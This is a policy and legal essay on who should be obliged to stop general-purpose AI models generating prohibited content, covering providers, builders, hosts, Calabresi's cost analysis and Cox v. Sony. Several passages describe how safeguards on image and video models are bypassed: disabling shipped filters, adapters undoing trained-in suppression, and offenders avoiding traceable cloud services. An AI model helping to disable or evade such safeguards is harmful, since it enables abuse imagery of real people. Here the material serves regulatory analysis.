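# Who should be obliged to stop general-purpose AI models producing prohibited content

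## Who makes, builds on and hosts AI models, and what content is prohibited

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large collections of text, images or video, that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants all run on such models. Because the models are so versatile, it is hard to separate misuse from legitimate use. A model that can retouch a wedding photograph can usually also produce a fake nude of one of the guests, unless somebody has taken steps to stop it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the documented misuses. The last of these means nude or sexual images of a real, identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. The report finds that systematic data on how common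 and how severe these misuses are is limited.

Lawmakers could require any of several parties to take those steps, because a single AI product can involve many companies. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) lists suppliers of data and computing power, model developers, hosting services, firms that adapt models and application developers. Four parties matter most for prohibited content. The model provider trains a model and releases it or offers access to it, as OpenAI does. An application builder turns a model into a product that people use, often without having trained anything. A host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores models and lets others download or run them. The user types the request for content.

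None of the four knows everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the gaps for AI supply chains in general. The provider knows the model's limits and known failures but not how people will use it. The builder adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, and is often smaller and less technically capable. The user knows the purpose but may not know about faults further up the chain. The paper concludes that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This is a real difficulty for the companies, but the argument seems less persuasive for a user who deliberately asks for a forbidden picture, because that user knows all that matters morally.

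### One request, three ways of supplying the model

If a man wants to use an AI model to turn a photograph of a clothed colleague into a nude image, who can stop him depends mostly on where the model runs.

A trained model consists largely of weights, the learned numbers that turn a request into a picture. A large image model can have tens of billions of them, stored as ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can run and alter the model. A model is closed if its provider keeps the weights on computers it controls, and open-weight if the provider lets anyone download them. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model or application from producing prohibited content. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that checks each request. A provider can also build safeguards into the weights by leaving pornography out of the training data or by training the finished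 model further to suppress it.

**The provider's own app.** Each request to OpenAI's image generator is first checked by classifiers, which are models trained to sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, according to the company's safety document *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. OpenAI can refuse the request at this stage, before it reaches the image model. If the request passes, another model examines the text and the uploaded photograph, and later the finished picture, before the user sees a result. The version released in September 2026 has the same foundations with some added safeguards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The provider can therefore see the whole exchange, block it at several points, and change the filters or the model for everybody at once, while the man can only reword his request.

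A developer may not use the control it has over a model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late December 2025 people widely misused the image-editing feature of Grok, a closed model from xAI, to make intimate images of others without consent. The feature produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

**Another company's app.** Now the man opens a photo editor built by a small firm that never trained a model. The app sends his photograph and his words to the provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's, and receives the picture the same way. Both companies can see the request, and either can block it. The builder also knows who holds the account and what the app is for.

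The provider sees less of what users do than the builder does, and the builder can limit this further. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Those logs don't necessarily show which of the builder's customers wrote each prompt. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that builders attach a scrambled identifier for each person, so that the provider can trace abuse to one end user without learning a name. Builders whom OpenAI approves can have their customers' content left out of the logs altogether. In return, they take responsibility for their users' conduct and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. Under every setting, OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected items for a person to review.

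That privacy makes some serious risks harder to detect. Safety systems compatible with it had judged each interaction separately, but some risks show only across several, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which announces a partial remedy. The provider also still holds the model's weights, so a builder who wants fine-tuning, meaning further training that changes how an existing model behaves, has to have the provider do it.

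Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, publishes the weights of its FLUX.2-dev model on Hugging Face. To download them from the *FLUX.2-dev* page, a visitor must log in, share contact information and accept a licence and a use policy. Black Forest Labs (2025) announced that a version of the model runs on a consumer graphics card.

If the model handles the man's request badly, he can look for an adapter, a small add-on file made by fine-tuning. It gives the model a new skill, style or likeness without changing its original weights. Adapters take few resources to make. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, found that 20 to 30 existing pictures of a child can be enough for a realistic likeness, with as little as 15 minutes of training on an ordinary computer. The charity's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that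 the files work offline and are easy to share.

When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, only they see their requests. The host has a record of the download, and the provider has at most some contact details. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that others can run open weights without the developer's oversight, and that nobody can withdraw all the copies if a flaw turns up after release. The company filters pornography and known abuse material out of its training data, then fine-tunes the model to suppress what remains. It supplies filters with the weights, and the licences for its most capable models require licensees to use them. After release, it asks websites to take down services that misuse its models.

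A filter supplied alongside the weights is the weakest of these measures. Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion with one in August 2022, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that anyone who downloaded the system could trivially disable it. Safeguards trained into the weights take more work to undo, but how much more has to be measured. Black Forest Labs could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or adapters in its own tests, although it expects its models to be harder to alter than others.

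Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen offenders on dark-web forums advise each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine because, unlike with a downloaded model, a company might keep the data and trace them.

Companies can also run open-weight models on servers and offer access to them online. Cloud companies including Replicate and Cloudflare offer FLUX.2-dev this way through APIs, according to Black Forest Labs, and a builder can run a downloaded model behind its own app. Whoever operates the model can then see requests and block them, but the company that trained it does not see them. Apps made specifically to undress people in images can work this way, using a modified open-weight model.

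### What someone must know to recognise prohibited content

All of this assumes that a company can tell from the request that the result would be unlawful. Sometimes the picture is enough to tell, but often the answer depends on a fact that the picture doesn't show.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. Nobody's permission can make it lawful, so a reviewer or classifier needs only the image and a judgement about apparent age. That judgement can be hard, and national laws differ at the edges. British law forbids generating such material even when it is wholly synthetic. According to an Internet Watch Foundation summary from early 2026, prosecutors in the United States can use child abuse laws where the image depicts a real child and obscenity laws where it is entirely artificial. One district court had held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated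 material, though not its production. A bill then before the British Parliament would cover models as well as the material itself, making it an offence to make, possess or supply a model built to generate it.

Whether an intimate image of an adult is prohibited also depends on whether the person is real and identifiable, and whether they consented. When Black Forest Labs had its models tested, human labellers looked for, among other things, a person in a state of undress who remained identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded image or general knowledge. A picture doesn't show whether its subject consented, so a test like this uses identifiability instead. A filter based on the same principle will also refuse an adult who wants a nude portrait of herself. A company may reasonably accept that error, because producing an intimate image of someone who didn't consent is much worse. An artist's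 app could avoid the error by collecting signed releases, but the upstream model provider could not.

Providers are even less likely to have the knowledge needed to identify copyright infringement and defamation. A drawing of a famous cartoon character may infringe copyright when a stranger sells it on T-shirts but be lawful when the studio's advertising agency orders it, and many countries give some protection to parody or quotation. Defamation, roughly a false statement that damages someone's reputation, depends on whether the statement is true and how the audience will understand it, and a filter has no access to either. The builder may know about licences and the user may know about the intended audience, which weakens the case for making the provider check everything.

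The law has not clearly followed that logic. The official documents and court rulings examined in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) put primary responsibility for copyright on model developers, and none contained an enforcement mechanism that applies to the companies deploying the models. However, part of that responsibility concerns how developers acquire the works they train on, which is a separate issue from whether a particular output infringes copyright.

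*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) helps explain why the content classes call for different treatment. It distinguishes three ways a state can protect an entitlement. The state can require anyone who wants the thing to get the holder's agreement first, let others take it for a price the state sets, or forbid its transfer even between willing parties. The ban on child sexual abuse material resembles the outright prohibition. Intimate images fit the rule of prior agreement, since a woman whose picture has been passed around her workplace never agreed to give it up for compensation set by a court. Copyright is mixed, because the owner can refuse a licence but much infringement ends in payment.

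### Preventing, removing and paying

A duty to prevent applies before anyone has suffered harm. The company must test the model, filter requests or keep certain data out of training, and an authority can penalise it for failing even if no victim has come forward. One example is the European Union's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

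A duty to act on notice starts when somebody complains. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent. Notice suits copyright well because owners know what they have licensed and the company does not. For intimate images, it comes only after people have seen them. The victim also needs someone to notify. She can ask a host to delete an adapter that reproduces her face, but if a stranger has a copy on a laptop, she can ask only the stranger to delete it.

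Liability lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for the harm they fail to prevent. This works only if the victim can find the right defendant and prove the case. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows a less obvious weakness in accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If neither knows what precautions cost the other, and a court will later put the loss on whichever could have acted more cheaply, each does too little and hopes the other will do more. This is because each pays in full for its own precautions, while both benefit from the smaller chance of being sued. A fine for breaking a rule of conduct removes this temptation, because one party's care does not excuse the other's breach.

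A provider and a builder who could each install a filter are somewhat like that pair. But Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model concerns parties who cannot settle the matter between themselves, such as two drivers about to collide, whereas a provider and a builder can specify in their contract who filters what. A provider and the anonymous maker of an adapter have only a licence, which the adapter's maker can ignore. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also acknowledge that they describe an ideal regulator, free of problems such as capture by the industry.

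### The least-cost avoider

The best-known economic answer to who should carry a duty comes from Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman's *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents* ranks it as the most important work on tort theory (the law of civil wrongs) in half a century. Calabresi proposed looking past fault to find the arrangement with the lowest combined cost of harm and precautions. The cost of harm should fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, called the "least-cost avoider" or "cheapest cost avoider". The full account also includes the costs of spreading losses and running the legal system, as Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*.

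Taken literally, Calabresi's argument places responsibility on the user. The man with the photograph can avoid the harm at no cost by not asking for the image. Laws against making or sharing such images already apply to people like him, and Calabresi's argument doesn't require exempting him. But the cost of running the legal system also matters, and it is high when offenders are numerous and hard to find. A substantial fraction of them are teenagers, according to Kamachee and colleagues. The practical question is which company should be responsible in addition to the user.

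An example with invented figures shows how the comparison works. One provider sells access to an image model, forty builders have made apps on it, and one host stores models for download. Without safeguards, people would make 10,000 prohibited images a year. If the harm of each is priced at €1,000, the total is €10 million a year. Any such price is crude, and Calabresi and Melamed themselves note that "costs" include losses that it would seem callous to express in money. Readers who reject the price can still compare the cost of stopping one image.

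While the model is closed, all 10,000 images pass through the forty apps and then the provider. The provider can filter everything for €2 million a year and stop 9,000 of the images. The builders know their customers better and could stop 9,500 between them, but each would need its own €150,000 filter, for a total of €6 million. The host plays no role because the weights are not on its site.

If the provider publishes the weights, it can no longer filter requests. In this example, 2,000 of the images then come from the forty apps, each running its own copy of the model, and 8,000 come from people at home using adapters from the host. The provider can spend €3 million treating the model before release, but this stops only 3,000 images because adapters undo much of the treatment. The host can spend €1 million screening adapters, which stops half of the images made at home.

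| Who acts (invented figures) | Yearly cost | Images stopped | Cost per image stopped | Precautions plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model: provider filters requests | €2m | 9,000 | €222 | €3m |
| Closed model: forty builders filter | €6m | 9,500 | €632 | €6.5m |
| Open weights: provider treats model before release | €3m | 3,000 | €1,000 | €10m |
| Open weights: forty builders filter | €6m | 1,900 | €3,158 | €14.1m |
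| Open weights: host screens adapters | €1m | 4,000 | €250 | €7m |

With a closed model, the provider can prevent prohibited content at far lower cost than anyone else, mainly because one filter can replace forty. If the provider publishes the weights, the host can prevent it at the lowest cost, but 6,000 images still get through.

The result for open weights depends heavily on the guess that treating the model before release stops only 30 per cent of the images. If the treatment resisted adapters better and stopped 70 per cent, the provider would prevent 7,000 images for its €3 million, about €429 each, and the total would fall to €6 million, lower than if the host acted alone. Much of the disagreement about open-weight models is therefore about how long built-in safeguards last once other people hold the weights.

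Legislators will rarely have figures even this good. When they don't, Calabresi and Melamed suggest putting the cost on whoever can most cheaply correct a mistaken choice by bargaining with the party who should have carried it. For closed models, this again points to the provider, which already has a contract with every builder and can pass the work on, much as OpenAI does with the builders whose content it leaves out of its logs. The rule helps less with open-weight models. Black Forest Labs' licence terms require filters, but Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms for an open-weight model effectively unenforceable.

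Looking for a single cheapest party makes most sense when precautions are perfect substitutes, so that once one party has taken care, further care by the other is wasted. Filters are rarely perfect substitutes, so the search can also mislead. In the closed-model example, 1,000 images still get past the provider. If half of those came through one portrait-editing app, and a €150,000 filter there caught 400 of them, it would prevent €400,000 of harm. That filter would be well worth adding, though filters in all forty apps would not be. With open weights and the more durable treatment, adding the host's screening would cost another €1 million and stop half of the 2,400 images still made at home, reducing the total from €6 million to €5.8 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point about AI supply chains that when several parties can each reduce a harm,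 a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to invest too little.

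## The view that toolmakers answer only for wrongs they intend

Many technology companies and legal commentators hold that a company supplying a general-purpose tool should answer for a customer's wrong only if it meant customers to use the tool that way. Calabresi's least-cost avoider, by contrast, has to pay whether or not it intended the harm.

People who hold this view look first to the user. Someone who sells T-shirts of a cartoon character drawn by an image model chose the character and keeps the money. In *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Lyons (2026) argues that liability should generally rest with the person directly responsible, not with an intermediary whose service that person used in an unintended way. Lyons expects this principle to protect AI developers when users independently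 decide to make infringing images, unless the developer designed or marketed the system for that purpose.

Making toolmakers liable for their users' wrongs could also hurt lawful users. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed, so a company that had to pay for the misconduct of all its users could face claims in the billions. Its safest response might be to severely limit the product or never release it.

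Another worry is that if foreseeing misuse were enough for liability, juries would in effect decide how engineers must build things. Almost any misuse of a general-purpose tool is foreseeable, and a claimant could always point to some extra filter or restriction that might have prevented the harm. It is also hard to see where such liability would stop. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) notes that an electric company also makes online piracy possible. Under a rule based on intent, an engineer can know in advance to avoid promoting the product for infringement or building something that has no other real use.

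The view has a broad following. The US government, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, Google and X Corp. all filed briefs supporting the internet provider in *Cox v. Sony Music*, the 2026 Supreme Court case on which the view now rests, though they may not accept every step of the argument.

AI companies have since relied on the ruling in their own cases. Newspapers gave up their claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had knowingly contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users, and a judge dismissed those claims for good in August, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports. Microsoft (2026) then asked the court to dismiss a similar claim by book authors, who said it had knowingly helped OpenAI infringe by building the company a supercomputer. Microsoft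 argued that helping someone after learning of their infringement is not enough to make it liable. It also argued that the custom design of the machine did not matter, because OpenAI could have used it to train models on licensed books.

This is an argument about secondary liability, meaning legal responsibility for someone else's wrong. The US Copyright Act has no express rule on it, so judges have made the rules, mostly in disputes over machines and services that people used for copying.

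### Sony v. Universal: the video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, the first video recorder for home use. Viewers were using it to copy broadcast programmes without permission, and the studios said Sony contributed by selling it to them. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed in 1984 by five votes to four. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that the justices first voted five to four for the studios, before Justice O'Connor reconsidered.

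The Court borrowed its rule from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary product is not liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe a patent. Selling copying equipment is likewise not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The justices were balancing other people's freedom to do business in unrelated areas against the copyright owner's need for effective protection.

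The Court found two such uses for the Betamax, both of which involved recording a programme at home to watch later. The first was recording programmes whose copyright owners did not object. These owners included the big sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, who testified that such recording was good for families. The second was recording programmes whose owners did object, which the Court held was fair use and so needed no permission.

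As worded, the test depends on what a product can do, so the share of buyers who infringe isn't decisive. Any general-purpose AI model would pass easily. Supporters of the toolmaker view often say that most uses are lawful, which is more than the test requires.

### MGM v. Grokster: file sharing

The next cases concerned software for sharing music over the internet. Napster kept a central index of the files its users offered. In 2001 an appeals court held that Napster was probably liable because it could search the index for infringing files and block the users sharing them. Napster could not comply with the resulting court order and closed.

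Grokster and StreamCast offered similar software without a central index, so the companies could not control how people used it once they had it. Users mainly exchanged copyrighted music and films. The companies pointed out that people could also exchange lawful files, and the appeals court held that *Sony* protected the companies.

In 2005 the Supreme Court disagreed. It explained that under *Sony*, a court may not presume that a company has a bad purpose merely because it sells a product with substantial lawful uses and knows that some buyers infringe. But a court may still consider other evidence of purpose. Under the rule called inducement, a company that distributes a product to promote infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that results.

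The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, a group known for wanting pirated music. Neither had tried to develop a filter. Both earned money from advertising, so heavier use brought in more revenue. The Court held that a jury could find them liable on this evidence, but added that the missing filter would not have been enough by itself. That limit partly addresses the worry about courts redesigning technology, though the lack of a filter still counted against the companies once there was other evidence against them.

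### Cox v. Sony Music: internet access

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired a firm to trace illegal music sharing, and over roughly two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to infringe copyright. Under Cox's policy, subscribers first received warnings and temporary suspensions, and could lose their service after 13 notices. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement during that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified.

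A jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court set the damages aside but held that Cox was still liable for contributing to infringement, because it had kept serving customers it knew were infringing. Lower courts had for over fifty years applied the same standard, under which anyone who knows of an infringement and materially contributes to it is liable.

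In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that it tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox was not liable on either ground because it had discouraged infringement, though only weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

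Thomas gave few reasons for limiting the list to two. He wrote that Congress ordinarily says so when it wants secondary liability, and that the Court was "loath to expand" what earlier cases had recognised. The record companies objected that Congress had already passed a safe harbour for internet providers that cut off repeat infringers, which would be pointless if those providers faced no liability anyway. Thomas replied that providing a defence to liability does not create that liability.

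Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the two-route limit. She read *Sony* and *Grokster* as leaving room for other forms of liability from the common law, which judges develop case by case. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which requires an intention to help a wrong succeed. To show how far the majority's rule reaches, she imagined a customer who tells a company he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under that rule, the company can sell him one without risking liability.

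Cox would also win under her approach, because it couldn't tell who had infringed. A notice identified only a connection, which many people in a household or college residence may share. The infringer could even have been a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

### What the user's guilt and the lawful uses prove

The law often holds two people responsible for one harm, so the user's wrong doesn't show that nobody else did wrong. Even the majority in *Cox* conceded that pursuing each infringer "does little to stem the tide". With AI, the company's model draws the picture, so the company may be more than a supplier to somebody else's wrong, but that question needs separate treatment.

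The argument from lawful uses depends on what the company would have to do. If it can only sell the product or withdraw it, a ban takes the product away from everyone, including families recording children's television. A filter that refuses one kind of request restricts lawful users much less, though it will sometimes refuse lawful requests by mistake. The *Sony* test was made for products that can only be sold or withdrawn, and it seems less persuasive when the company can filter requests.

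Much also depends on how a court defines the product. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued only over scripts in NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models. They said the scripts' sole purpose was to fetch and prepare a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA compared the whole toolkit to Cox's internet service. In May 2026, at an early stage of the case, the court took the authors' account as true and let the claim proceed, according to *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, a review of the first rulings by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model might not expose its maker to liability, while an adapter that reproduces one studio's character might. A claim over the adapter would still be far from certain to succeed, because anyone the studio licensed could use it lawfully.

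### A product sold and a service supervised

Sony sold a recorder and had nothing more to do with the buyer. It knew that some buyers would infringe but had no way of knowing which. A service provider deals with its customers every month, and Ochoa criticises the majority in *Cox* for overlooking this difference. The provider may know nothing about a customer at first but later learn that the customer is infringing, which raises the question of what it should do. In April 2025, before *Cox*, the judge in a case against OpenAI and Microsoft refused to dismiss the newspapers' claims on the basis of *Sony*, partly because the companies had an "ongoing relationship" with users, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025).

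Lyons welcomes the ruling because he reads *Cox* as extending the protection to services even where the provider could in theory monitor its customers and control misuse. That is a fair reading of the majority's wording, which covers any "provider of a service" and makes no exception for providers that can supervise their customers.

A better reason for treating products and services alike is that companies would otherwise have an incentive to give up control of their services to avoid liability. Napster's successors did something similar when they tried to avoid the same liability by doing without a central index. An AI company in the same position might publish its model's weights and lose the ability to filter anything. However, *Cox* only removes the penalty for keeping control and gives the company no reason to use that control.

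The facts of *Cox* also made leniency easy to justify. Internet providers can't directly control how people use a connection, and the remedy the record companies wanted would have cut off whole households. A company that runs a closed model can refuse to generate a single picture without interrupting the customer's other work. The majority's rule covers such a company, but the facts that made the result in *Cox* reasonable mostly don't apply to it. They apply better to the provider of an open-weight model, which, like Sony, cannot see how people use its product after release.

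Copyright law also imposes vicarious liability, which makes a company liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it knew nothing about the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of an entertainment venue whose owner was liable for infringing music performed there. *Cox* did not change this doctrine. The appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An AI company that charges for each picture would find that defence harder to make.

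### Knowing and doing nothing

There is a reasonable case for sheltering a company that knows about infringement and does nothing, because a notice is only an accusation and may be wrong. If ignoring notices leads to ruinous damages, a cautious company will act on nearly every one, and accused customers will be penalized without a hearing. Ochoa, who would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, agrees with her result partly because losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged copying.

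These are good reasons to demand reliable knowledge and a proportionate response. They don't justify treating a company that is certain of a wrong, and could stop it with little effort or expense, like one that has never heard of it. As Sotomayor explains, the common law has long treated people who act while substantially certain of a result as if they wanted it. Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable for the shooting, even without wanting anyone to die.

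Lower courts may already be looking for ways to keep the distinction. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, a photographer said that the platform had ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures. The court let the claims proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit tentatively takes this to mean that *Cox* does not protect a company that is wilfully blind to specific infringement. But the majority in *Cox* wrote that liability cannot rest only on knowledge and insufficient action, and it is hard to see why taking no action should be different, so the *Grecco* ruling may not survive an appeal.

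Much of the majority's reasoning in *Cox*, such as the worry about juries redesigning products, concerns whether judges should create a duty to act, not whether anyone should. It has little force against a legislature that writes a specific duty in advance, after hearing from engineers. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, told senators in May that *Cox* had left "a bit of a hole in the law". Congress could fill it by defining how much knowledge or help makes a company liable. *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (Bercu, 2026) replies that the Court neither endorsed piracy nor told internet providers to ignore infringement. That is true, but a provider that does ignore infringement now faces much less risk of liability.

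### Aiding and abetting outside copyright

Sotomayor took her approach from two recent cases outside copyright law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs said that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by the Islamic State by knowingly hosting the group's propaganda, recommending it through their algorithms, and doing too little to find and remove it. The Court rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires consciously and culpably taking part in a wrong so as to help it succeed. The platforms had given the group no special treatment, and the link between their services and the attack was too remote.

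*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned guns that reached Mexican drug cartels through unlawful sales by American dealers. The Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew of these sales, but Mexico had not identified particular sales that they assisted. The manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers supplied the cartels.

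Knowing that some customers will do wrong is therefore not enough under these cases either, which favors a company that knows only that people misuse its image model. The general rule differs from *Cox* when the company knows about specific wrongdoing. If a provider's own staff confirm that one account is producing infringing pictures, and the company keeps serving it to keep the subscription, the copyright owner would still need to show inducement or a service with no real lawful use under *Cox*. Sotomayor's approach would let a jury consider whether the company intended to help. That intent would be harder to show if the provider sells access through another firm's app and can't tell the customers apart, because the app's owner then resembles the gun distributor. The resemblance is only partial, though, since the provider's computers still handle every request.

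### Where the doctrine stops

*Cox* is a ruling about contributory copyright infringement, and Lyons accepts that it creates no general requirement of intent for intermediaries. Trademark law is closely related but has had a different rule since 1982. A company that keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing a trademark is responsible for the harm, which is very close to the standard the Court rejected in *Cox*. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes the trademark rule as older and potentially broader. A T-shirt bearing a studio's mascot could raise both copyright and trademark claims.

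The doctrine does not govern child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery. A woman whose colleague has used an app to undress her in a photograph often does not own the copyright, which normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, and her complaint is not about copying. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), a written statement to the Senate, Perlmutter asked Congress for a separate federal right against realistic but false AI depictions of people, famous or not. That right would apply to those who knowingly distribute the depictions, with a safe harbour for online services, so it would not settle what a model's maker has to do.

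Supporters of the toolmaker view can still argue by analogy. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation seems to have expected this, since it filed a brief against Cox despite having no obvious stake in pirated music. The arguments about user responsibility and about courts designing products also apply to sexual images, but the balance struck in *Sony* fits such images poorly. The justices were protecting lawful recording from a copyright owner's monopoly, and the same act of recording could be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose and the owner's wishes. The legality of sexual images of children does not depend on either, and blocking them burdens lawful users only through the filter's mistakes and whatever privacy they give up to the checks.

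## The view that model providers should carry the duty

A different view puts the main duty on the model provider, whatever its intentions, because its early decisions affect everyone who later uses the model. The provider chooses the training data, how much effort to spend on suppressing unwanted content, and whether to publish the weights. Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosts the critical bottlenecks in the supply of open-weight video models. A regulator could plausibly inspect ten developers, but not everyone who runs a model on their own graphics card. Some developers also have more money for testing. Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia all publish popular video models and can pay for tests that a two-person app company could not afford.

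Kamachee and colleagues criticise developers who train a realistic video model without effectively filtering out pornography, don't add sufficient safeguards after training, and publish the weights. They argue that a developer who does all three foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced. They also blame hosts that don't moderate, so they would not place the whole burden on the provider.

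Child-protection groups have asked providers for similar precautions. In 2024 the American charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published *Safety by Design* principles, under which developers should keep child abuse material out of training data and evaluate models for child safety before release. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI were among the companies that promised to follow them. Arkansas went further in April 2025 with a law that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". Unlike the rule in *Cox*, this test depends on the company's precautions and doesn't require that it intended to help anyone break the law.

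Two releases in 2022 show how much a provider's choices can matter. In April, OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 as a closed model, after filtering explicit pictures out of the training data. It also blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, and checked the generated images. Researchers still got the model to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. It had trained the model on LAION-5B, a web dataset that contained a lot of pornography and some child abuse material, and modified versions of the model became effective tools for making intimate images without consent.

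The two models differed in training data, filters and form of release, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Outsiders also contributed. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, let people teach a model someone's likeness from three to five photographs. But the provider's mistake was unusually hard for anyone else to correct. The makers of LAION-5B didn't release a cleaned version until August 2024, and people still use models trained on the old one.

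### What the providers of ten video models disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues found ten families of general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. To find out what providers do in practice, they read the developers' technical reports for any mention of measures against non-consensual intimate imagery, and checked the licences too.

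| Measure | Models for which it is mentioned | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 of 10 | Less than a paragraph each |
| Further training to suppress content or resist tampering | 1 of 10 (Cosmos) | A paragraph or more |
| Testing for the risk | 1 of 10 (CogVideoX) | Less than a paragraph |
| Staged deployment | 0 of 10 | None |
| Licence term on such imagery | 5 of 10 | A paragraph or more in three |

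Staged deployment means widening access gradually. A developer might first let people send requests to the model, then let them fine-tune it on the developer's own computers, and publish the weights only after seeing what they tried to do with it. None of the ten developers reported doing this. None reported testing its model after someone had fine-tuned it to produce sexual content either, although fine-tuned versions are a major source of misuse. The most common measure was a licence term, which takes almost no effort to write but does little once the weights are public.

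The survey measures disclosure, so some developers may have done more than they reported. The researchers read only English documents, and several of the developers are Chinese. They wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply, from the developers of CogVideoX. It said they had filtered some sexual material and tested the model's capabilities, but gave no quantities.

Disclosure can also make a safeguard sound more effective than it is. Alibaba reported filtering all the training data for its Wan 2.1 model with an automatic score for sexual content, but gave no further details. The Wan 2 family accounted for 62 per cent of the search hits for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, compared with 41 per cent of the hits for other video models. It also accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos found on Civitai. That figure mostly reflects the family's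 popularity, since it accounted for 91 per cent of the innocuous videos too, but a large part of the problem still involves one company's models.

Kamachee and colleagues doubt that developers will fix this voluntarily. Companies gain commercially by releasing models quickly, and they have a reason to keep quiet about safeguards because describing their filtering would give critics something to examine. This silence protects the whole industry, since outsiders can't connect a particular omission with a particular harm. The researchers ran into this problem themselves. They think regulation, liability and transparency requirements can counteract these incentives, but acknowledge that some measures, such as staged deployment, would burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

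### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

The misuse of Grok is a useful test of the argument because xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI) made and controlled both the model and the chatbot, and owned X, the social network where the pictures appeared. Grok is a closed model, so the company could change its safeguards at any time.

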